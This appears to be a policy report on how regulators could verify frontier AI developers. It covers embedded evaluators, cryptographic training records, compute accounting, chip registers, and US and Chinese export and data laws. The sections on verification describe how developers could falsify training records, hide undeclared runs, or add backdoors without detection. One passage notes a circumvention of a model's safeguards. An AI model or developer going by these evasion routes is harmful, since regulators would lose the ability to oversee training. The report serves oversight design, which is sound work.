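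The EU's AI Office is exploring how to use embedded evaluation and plans an online workshop on it for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which internal models, logs and incident records evaluators should see, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay the evaluators' reports. It also raises the possibility that a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators. It cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and principles by Apollo Research as starting points.

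Grading private evaluators might suit the Commission better than trying to send its own officials, because private evaluators need only the developer's agreement to enter. But the Commission would receive the same redacted report as everyone else unless the evaluators' contract let them show it what the developer had redacted.

### Captured inspectors and tidy versions

Inspectors who spend months inside a company may come to see things its way. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that auditors with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic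 wishes.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can be too deferential to the banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, and one employee told the reviewer that they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

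METR's record is some evidence that outside evaluators will expose problems a developer could otherwise hide. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including those about weak monitoring and the warning threshold, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. Still, METR agreed in each of these 2026 reviews that the risk was low or very low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use. Evaluators could report such a conclusion more easily if a law guaranteed their access and a public fund paid them.

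Experts without ties to the industry would remain hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. The AI Office's workshop may cover rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take certain jobs. Such rules would reduce the influence of possible future employers but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

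The other worry is that the company will hide its problems from evaluators. Managers could move awkward conversations out of the chat system or steer evaluators towards the best-run teams. A long stay makes this harder, because dozens of people would have to keep up the deception through deadlines and emergencies, and an evaluator with a badge can sit with an engineer whom nobody has prepared. But six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so even METR's team will depend on the company's own search tools and on employees who are willing to say where to look.

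## What evidence a developer could give about how a model was trained

A training run is a calculation that someone else can repeat. With the same starting point, data and settings, another set of chips should produce almost the same model weights. Repeating whole runs would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. But an inspector can still learn a good deal by repeating small parts of a run.

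### The training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a detailed record of every large run. It would contain:

- the training data, in the order in which the model saw them
- the training code and its settings, such as how far the weights move at each step
- the random seed, a number from which a computer generates a repeatable series of "random" choices
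- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run

Developers already save checkpoints routinely. These divide the run into segments, and an inspector can check any segment separately. The inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips working in parallel introduce tiny differences in the arithmetic. The inspector therefore compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

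error = distance between the re-run and the recorded result ÷ average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

Repeating a training segment known to have been reported honestly shows how much error to expect from the chips alone. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh at Stanford found a way to remove this error for small models. The developer records how its chips rounded certain numbers, and an auditor with a different type of chip can then reproduce the weights exactly.

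### Fixing the record in time

A developer could invent a record after the training run, so the regulator needs proof of when the record was made. A cryptographic commitment provides that proof. A public formula turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer sends the regulator fingerprints of its data and settings before training starts, and fingerprints of the checkpoints as it saves them. If an inspector later asks for a file, its fingerprint must match the one the developer sent.

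Fingerprints suit a regulator in another country because a company in California can send them to Brussels without sending any data or code. If the company fingerprints each data file and then fingerprints the whole list, an inspector can ask for one file and confirm that it was on the list, without seeing the others. The company could still delete a file, but then it couldn't produce that file if asked. The AI Act gives the European Commission no express power to make model developers keep such records, so for now a developer would have to keep them voluntarily.

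A commitment proves that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. In 2021 researchers proposed proof of learning, a scheme meant to let a model's owner prove who had trained it. By 2022 others had found that someone who already had the finished weights could cheat by picking starting weights close to them, or by designing data that pushed the weights toward them.

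Choi and colleagues counter both tricks by calculating the random seed from the fingerprints of the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger alters one letter of the data, both change unpredictably, so it is very hard to work backwards from a finished model. The researchers give reasons to think this defence is strong but do not prove that it is.

### What the tests caught and missed

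Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens of training data, and on published checkpoints from other models with up to a billion weights. They found that right after a model trains on a segment of data, it predicts text from that segment unusually well, and that this advantage then fades.

An inspector can test a developer's training record by checking whether each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, shows memory of the text it was supposedly just trained on. Checking 1% of the text in each segment between checkpoints adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. Invented checkpoints failed the test because they showed no memory of that text. The test also caught a record that joined two separate runs and records that listed more data than the model was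 trained on.

Secret extra data are harder to find, because an inspector cannot test whether a model remembers text the inspector doesn't know about. Re-running a segment of training showed a clear mismatch when the researchers had increased its data by half with similar text, or by only 5% with computer code. But the methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They cannot yet detect a small set of pirated books or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

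Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest model was very small by current standards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) still lists better tests for data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an open research problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 200 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula given earlier counts only these active ones:

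6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run takes about 1.04 million chip-days, or 104 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs 14 megawatts and uses about 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An inspector can compare these figures with the number of chips on site and the electricity meter readings.

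This comparison is called compute accounting. If the inspector counts 12,000 chips instead of 10,000, about 208,000 chip-days are unexplained. That would be enough computing for a second training run of 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the developer should show what the extra 2,000 chips were doing.

The result depends heavily on how efficiently the chips worked. If they performed 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the declared run needed only 694,000 chip-days. The developer could have used the remaining 347,000 chip-days for a secret run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the chip count would still look right. An inspector therefore needs an independent estimate of the chips' efficiency, and could get one by timing a few re-runs.

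Re-runs also test whether the record is genuine. Suppose it has 1,000 segments, of which 5% are false, and the inspector repeats 50 chosen at random:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This figure assumes that the developer committed to the record before learning which segments the inspector would choose, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs expose only 80% of false segments, the chance of detection falls to 87%. If re-runs expose every false segment but only 1% of the segments are false, it falls to about 39%. A developer that needs to falsify only one segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

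Fifty re-runs would take 5% of the original computing, or about five days on all 10,000 chips. Few regulators have access to that much computing. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips while saving checkpoints more often. If the developer split the segment into 100 pieces, the inspector could repeat one piece in about ten chip-days, given enough chips to hold the model. A forger would have to hide the false step in one of the pieces, so the inspector should use the memory test, which takes less computing, to decide which piece to repeat.

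### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

The formula works well for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It works badly for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to produce the attempts at tasks from which it learns. Choi and colleagues assume that producing a token takes a third as much computing as training on one, or about two operations for each active weight. If the model in the example writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 2 trillion of them, the total is:

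2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ + 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The original formula gives only 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the 2 trillion training tokens. Chips may also stand idle while slow attempts finish, so chip-days are a less reliable measure of how much training took place.

Commitments are harder too, because the model creates its training data during the run. Both 2023 papers state that their defences don't extend to this kind of training. A developer could fingerprint each batch of attempts as the model produces it, but an inspector would still have to check that the model wrote them. That check requires the model to give the same answer twice, which current systems often fail to do.

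An inspector who verified only pretraining could miss much of what makes a model capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic presents the three versions as an example of what reinforcement learning can add.

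### Training that nobody declared

Even a perfect record of one training run does not show that the developer did no others. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where confirming that declarations were correct did not show that they were complete. A developer could hide a run on chips the inspector already knows about, on rented chips, or in a secret data centre.

A developer can log everything its known chips do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a company database that lists each job with its chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data. They examine ways to falsify these logs and argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their purpose of checking how a company divides its computing between research and other work, but it is too inaccurate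 to rule out a secret run. For a developer with 500,000 chips, 6% of a year's computing is about 11 million chip-days, enough for ten runs like the one in the example.

Shavit would have the chips themselves keep evidence. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. If it could not, the inspector would have found an undeclared run. The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part:

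chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. Suppose a secret run uses 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, and each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one fingerprint, so q is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of detection. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector needs to check 242 for the same chance.

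This method requires new chip software that the developer cannot switch off unnoticed. Shavit expects a well-funded cheat to be able to defeat the software, so inspectors would also examine the chips for physical tampering. Because no simple test can yet distinguish training from the chips' other work, some chips would have to be exempt, and the inspector could verify only the rest.

The developer's own logs don't cover rented chips, and many chips are available to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. But at $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $50 million, which should appear in the developer's accounts and the cloud company's invoices. A regulator could compare the two, though a developer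 might rent through a front company. If the cloud company has offices in the regulator's country, its records may be easier to obtain than the developer's.

A secret data centre would be the hardest to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because a developer can spread training over many small sites. Shavit suggests an international register that records each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make these chips. Inspectors would check a random sample of the registered chips to confirm that the owners still had them.

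Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Detecting a run of 10²⁴ operations would take roughly ten times as many people. The register would also be incomplete from the start, because companies bought hundreds of thousands of chips before anyone tracked them.

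### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or "layers", for verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Each could in principle detect violations without the others, so anyone trying to cheat would have to evade all six. The table gives their assessment as of July 2025.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Chip designs that both sides have examined; replacement of insecure chips | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
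| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Devices that both sides trust, and a secure place to analyse the data | Not ready; some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Computing missing from the declared total; false training records | Sensors, sealed servers and trusted chips for the re-runs | Not ready; could be added to existing chips |
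| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Safe channels and good reasons to speak up | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to the right people | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and runs | Informants, intercepted messages and other sources | In use for other purposes; findings are hard to show to others |

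Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same topics but organise them by what governments want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether a test used the right model. They judge that most of the technical methods need years of development. As an alternative, they propose more physical access, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, without waiting for chips with built-in monitoring.

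That alternative is more useful to governments that have signed a treaty than to a regulator acting alone, which needs the home government's consent for every camera. The layers that rely on people are more useful to a lone regulator because it can open a whistleblower channel or talk to a former employee by video without new equipment, though the employee may still face legal risks at home.

One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to restrict the flow of data rather than analyse it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. Sending two terabytes of updates through a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than four hours, and a training run may need many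 thousands of such exchanges. Sending out 100,000 tokens of text a second would use less than 1% of the same connection.

Limiting communication between computers in a data centre requires regular access to the site but not to the developer's code. The limits would also hinder legitimate training, so they suit sites that claim only to serve customers. Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the limits would have to keep tightening.

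Another proposal places a secure processor beside each AI chip to check whether the chip's memory matches the declared work. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies they described had not yet been built or properly tested against attacks.

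Chips designed only to run models might reduce the problem, because they would need less monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper notes that the market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for pretraining, but a determined government might use them for it anyway unless designers prevented this.

### Does computing still reveal enough?

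All these schemes assume that a dangerous model takes a great deal of computing to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this in December, disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models anywhere. Better algorithms, rather than more computing, had produced most of the recent gains. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, and added that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

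Better algorithms could make inspections much harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the model in the example would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 10²⁴ after two. After two years, a developer could train a matching model in 104 days with about 280 chips instead of 10,000. Those chips would draw less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. To find them among 100,000 chips by Shavit's method, an inspector would have to check about 870 chips rather than 24.

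Computing may remain a better guide to the most advanced models. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a guess from outside the company, and a training record could show whether it is correct. Nesov thinks the implications for verification depend on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require.

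Developers also need chips to discover better algorithms. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half if Anthropic also expanded its research computing to keep its faster researchers supplied. The calculation uses a simple model of how researchers and chips combine to produce research, but it is a good reason to track a company's total research computing as well as its largest training run. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

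Regulators can also lower their training-compute thresholds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, the level the EU already uses. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress, and each further cut covers more harmless models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats training compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely by other means.

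Pretraining loss is a possible substitute for counting operations. It measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so an inspector with the weights from that stage could check it directly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's figure has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code and Anthropic used different data, so a regulator would have to set a common test. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

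### What a developer can prove

With existing methods, a developer can prove that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since. It can also show that a declared pretraining run is consistent with the chips and electricity at a site, although this check depends on the chips' efficiency being reported honestly. If it lets an inspector repeat random segments of the run, it can provide strong statistical evidence that most of the pretraining record is genuine. Researchers have demonstrated this only on small models, but a large developer could try it on its next run without new hardware.

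New equipment could let a developer prove that a known group of chips did only the declared work, and let an inspector check a record without seeing the secrets in it. Checking reinforcement learning would require this equipment and also new methods for checking the data that a model creates as it trains. Baker and colleagues think all of this is achievable, and they propose running pilot projects and trying to cheat the equipment before governments rely on it.

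A developer cannot prove that it did no other training anywhere in the world, or that it did not add a small set of forbidden data to a declared run. A complete register of chips would make large runs much harder to hide, but small runs could still go undetected, and the models they produce are becoming more powerful. Invoices, former employees and intelligence reports may expose a secret run, but the absence of such evidence does not prove that there was none.

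## When the developer's own government objects

Even if a developer is willing to give a foreign regulator all this evidence, its home government may tell it not to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them.

### How the White House interrupted British testing

An executive order of 2 June had already asked American developers to give the US government a voluntary preview of their most advanced models before any other "trusted partner" sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a few government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. By July the administration was also approving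 which companies could use the developers' restricted cybersecurity models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The White House called this voluntary too, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to American organisations. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

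On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered these models. A British official confirmed Politico's report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

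A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because a model that can find weaknesses in American networks endangers them until someone fixes those weaknesses. The second was "because they're American companies", which could justify excluding foreign testers permanently. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI had helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. American testers may have seen that model first, in which case the policy was about the order of testing.

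Neither company objected in public. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had released that model about three weeks before Politico's report. The White House may have made its request earlier than anyone reported, or Anthropic may have guessed what the government wanted.

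On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *The Telegraph*'s report seems to have been right, at least about OpenAI, which gave AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

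The request had no legal force, but Britain had no legal right to an evaluation. AISI depends on the goodwill of developers, and developers need Washington's goodwill much more than London's. The European Commission would have been in a stronger position. If OpenAI had refused an evaluation under the AI Act because the White House asked it to, an informal request would have been a poor defence against a fine. The White House would probably have had to issue a formal order or let the evaluation go ahead.

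Britain recovered its access within weeks because it is a close US ally and had a minister who could lobby Washington, and perhaps because AISI's results are useful to Americans. Most countries have neither advantage. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

### When showing a model to an inspector is an export

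The US government can also forbid access. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department acted after someone demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The department lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June.

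Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere, including those inside the United States.

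Inspectors may need a licence even if they take nothing out of the country, because the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers any inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, as well as spoken and written exchanges. Giving someone a password that leads to a release requires the same permission as sending the technology abroad. The table applies these rules to an AI inspection.

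| What a foreign inspector does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends questions to a model on the developer's servers | Probably not, since the inspector sees neither weights nor code |
| Reads unpublished training code on a screen | Yes |
| Opens or copies unpublished weights | Probably |
| Hears an engineer explain a secret training method | Probably |
| Compares a fingerprint of the weights with an earlier one | Probably not, since the fingerprint does not reveal the weights |
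| Downloads weights that the developer has published | Generally not |

An export is illegal only if it needs a licence and the company doesn't have one. The Biden administration put some model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. An American developer can therefore probably show its weights to a British or European official without a licence, unless the Commerce Department sends it a letter requiring one. Such a letter could block a visit within hours, even if the regulator had spent months arranging it.

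Lawyers disagree about whether merely letting someone abroad use a model can be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a strained reading of the rules, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside them and has said that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce could respond that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay considers this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet BIS does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

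*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal theory behind the June order plausible but says it is far from clear that remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the Commerce Department withdrew it a week later.

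Commerce would have a weaker case for banning foreign testing through an interface than for banning a visit at which inspectors could see the weights. But a developer is unlikely to challenge a ban in court for a foreign regulator's sake. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the June order, but obeyed it the same day.

### China's controls on models and data

China is building similar controls. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including models with public weights. On 16 October, Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that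 is already public.

Under these draft rules, European officials could still question a Chinese chatbot, and American testers could still download DeepSeek's published weights. But if the Commission wanted to run an unreleased, restricted model on its own computers, the developer would need the Chinese government's permission. The rules would therefore most affect the tests that require the deepest access.

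China already restricts handing records to foreign authorities. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids any organisation or person in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article covers any data stored there, whether or not it is secret or sensitive. It applies to regulators as well as police, because the Chinese term for law enforcement includes agencies that enforce administrative rules. A developer in Hangzhou should assume that it needs approval before it sends training logs to the EU's AI Office.

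Chinese authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. They can also close the business and fine the managers responsible. A large developer could lose far more to an EU fine of 3% of its worldwide sales, but it also has to consider that its staff and most of its business are in China.

Article 36 allows approval of foreign requests and requires China to handle them under its treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. In 2022, China agreed to let American inspectors see audit files, so approval is possible. But that approval came from a political agreement between governments, which an AI company could not have negotiated itself.

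Even private evaluators would be unwise to begin work in China without the government's consent. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover any documents or data related to national security. That March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for investors, and detained five Chinese employees.

Beijing can also resist foreign laws. Under rules from January 2021, the commerce ministry can forbid companies to comply with foreign measures that it considers an unjustified extension of another country's law. These rules mainly concern measures, such as American sanctions, that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, so they are poorly suited to blocking a safety inspection. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, may worry regulators more. It lets the government deny visas to people behind foreign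 measures that it considers discriminatory, and freeze their property in China. If Europe banned a Chinese model, Beijing might use the law against the officials responsible.

### What European judges told Nuctech

Like China, France and Britain have blocking laws. A French law of 1968, extended in 1980, forbids people from giving economic or technical documents to foreign authorities as evidence except through treaty channels. A British law of 1980 lets ministers forbid companies from complying with some foreign demands for documents.

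Switzerland has prosecuted a man for helping a foreign regulator. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the company's conduct in the vitamin market. The Commission fined Roche. Swiss police arrested Adams, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses because it had failed to protect his identity. An engineer who sent an AI developer's files to a foreign regulator could face similar charges at home.

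Courts in the country seeking the documents usually give blocking laws little weight. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the French law did not prevent American judges from ordering a French company to produce evidence. European judges took a similar view of Chinese law in the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

In April 2024 Commission officials inspected Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands because they suspected the company had received unfair subsidies. They asked for access to employees' email accounts on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection and to suspend it in the meantime. They argued that the Commission had no power over data in China and that handing it over could break Chinese law.

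The court's president refused to suspend the inspection in August 2024, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in March 2025. The judges accepted that the Commission may seek information held outside the EU about conduct that could affect the EU market. They rejected the argument that a company could refuse simply by citing another country's law, and found that Nuctech had not proved that compliance would break Chinese law. These rulings concerned only the request for suspension, so they did not finally settle whether the inspection was lawful. In December 2025 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Nuctech.

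The reasoning would help the AI Office if it inspected a chatbot company's premises in Dublin and asked for files on a server in California. It would help less against a developer with no European office, because inspectors would have nobody to ask in person. Even a final judgment for the Commission could not protect an employee in Beijing who opened the mailbox. The company would still have to choose which government to disobey, and it would probably obey the one that could arrest its staff.

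### Inspectors as spies

Governments have a good historical reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In 1991 the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, so they turned to national intelligence services for help. They even listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding them.

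In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had used the inspection teams for three years as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, partly to excuse its own obstruction, and the report gave it evidence. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, as part of a new commission whose staff were UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments.

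An AI inspector would also see information that intelligence services want, such as how a developer protects its network and which flaws its models have found in other people's software. Testers often work closely with these services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's latest hacking test, is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency. American officials could trust AISI and still worry about who else might see its findings.

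A regulator can best answer the government's objection by limiting what inspectors can take away. It can employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them, forbid them to pass information to intelligence services, and let the home government examine their equipment. Inspectors can leave their notes at the site and take home only agreed conclusions. UNSCOM had weaker protections, and it needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding weapons from it. A regulator checking a cooperative company does not need intelligence.

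These measures cannot erase what an inspector remembers or stop a government from secretly recruiting the inspector. Britain and the United States can probably accept these risks, since they already share a great deal of intelligence. The United States and China cannot be expected to accept them, and neither can adequately allay the other's suspicion of inspectors who work for a rival government.

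### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Every additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and stolen weights can't be recalled. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If the developer and four foreign regulators each hold one, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is about 10%.

A regulator can meet most of this objection by never taking a copy of the model's weights. It can test the model through an interface or on the developer's premises, or leave the weights in escrow with a third party. Inspections might also reduce the risk of theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a developer is a poor judge of how secure its weights are, and an outside check on its defences would be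 valuable.

Testing can also be dangerous, as the Mythos 5 incident at AISI showed. Anthropic says AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then standard practice for its cyber tests but no longer is. A home government could fairly insist on safe test procedures before it lets a foreign body run such a model.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because they can be so brief. An engineer may need only a minute to explain an idea that cuts the cost of training by a third, which would save a competitor about $17 million each time it did a training run like the $50 million one described earlier. A regulator can forbid its staff to reveal what they learn and make them wait before joining a competitor, but it may never find out who leaked an idea, and a court award of damages would not make the idea secret again.

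Inspectors do not need to know most of these secrets. To find out whether managers ignored a bad test result, inspectors need the result and the managers' messages, not the recipe for training the model. Someone investigating why a model behaves badly may need the recipe, and the objection has force in that case. A regulator should have to explain why a less revealing record would not be enough. If it cannot avoid seeing the secret, somebody has to decide whether answering the safety question is worth the risk, even with confidentiality rules in place.

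### One country's rules for another's industry

The objection to foreign control is partly democratic, because Americans cannot vote out the European Commission, yet its decisions can change how companies in California build products for the whole world. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). There is also a practical problem, because if 30 governments each wanted two weeks with a new model, one after another, the last would finish more than a year after the first began.

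The US government is willing to punish people it blames for foreign regulation. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind much of the EU's internet law, and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor speech. Foreign officials who want to inspect a developer in California will need US visas, which the government could refuse.

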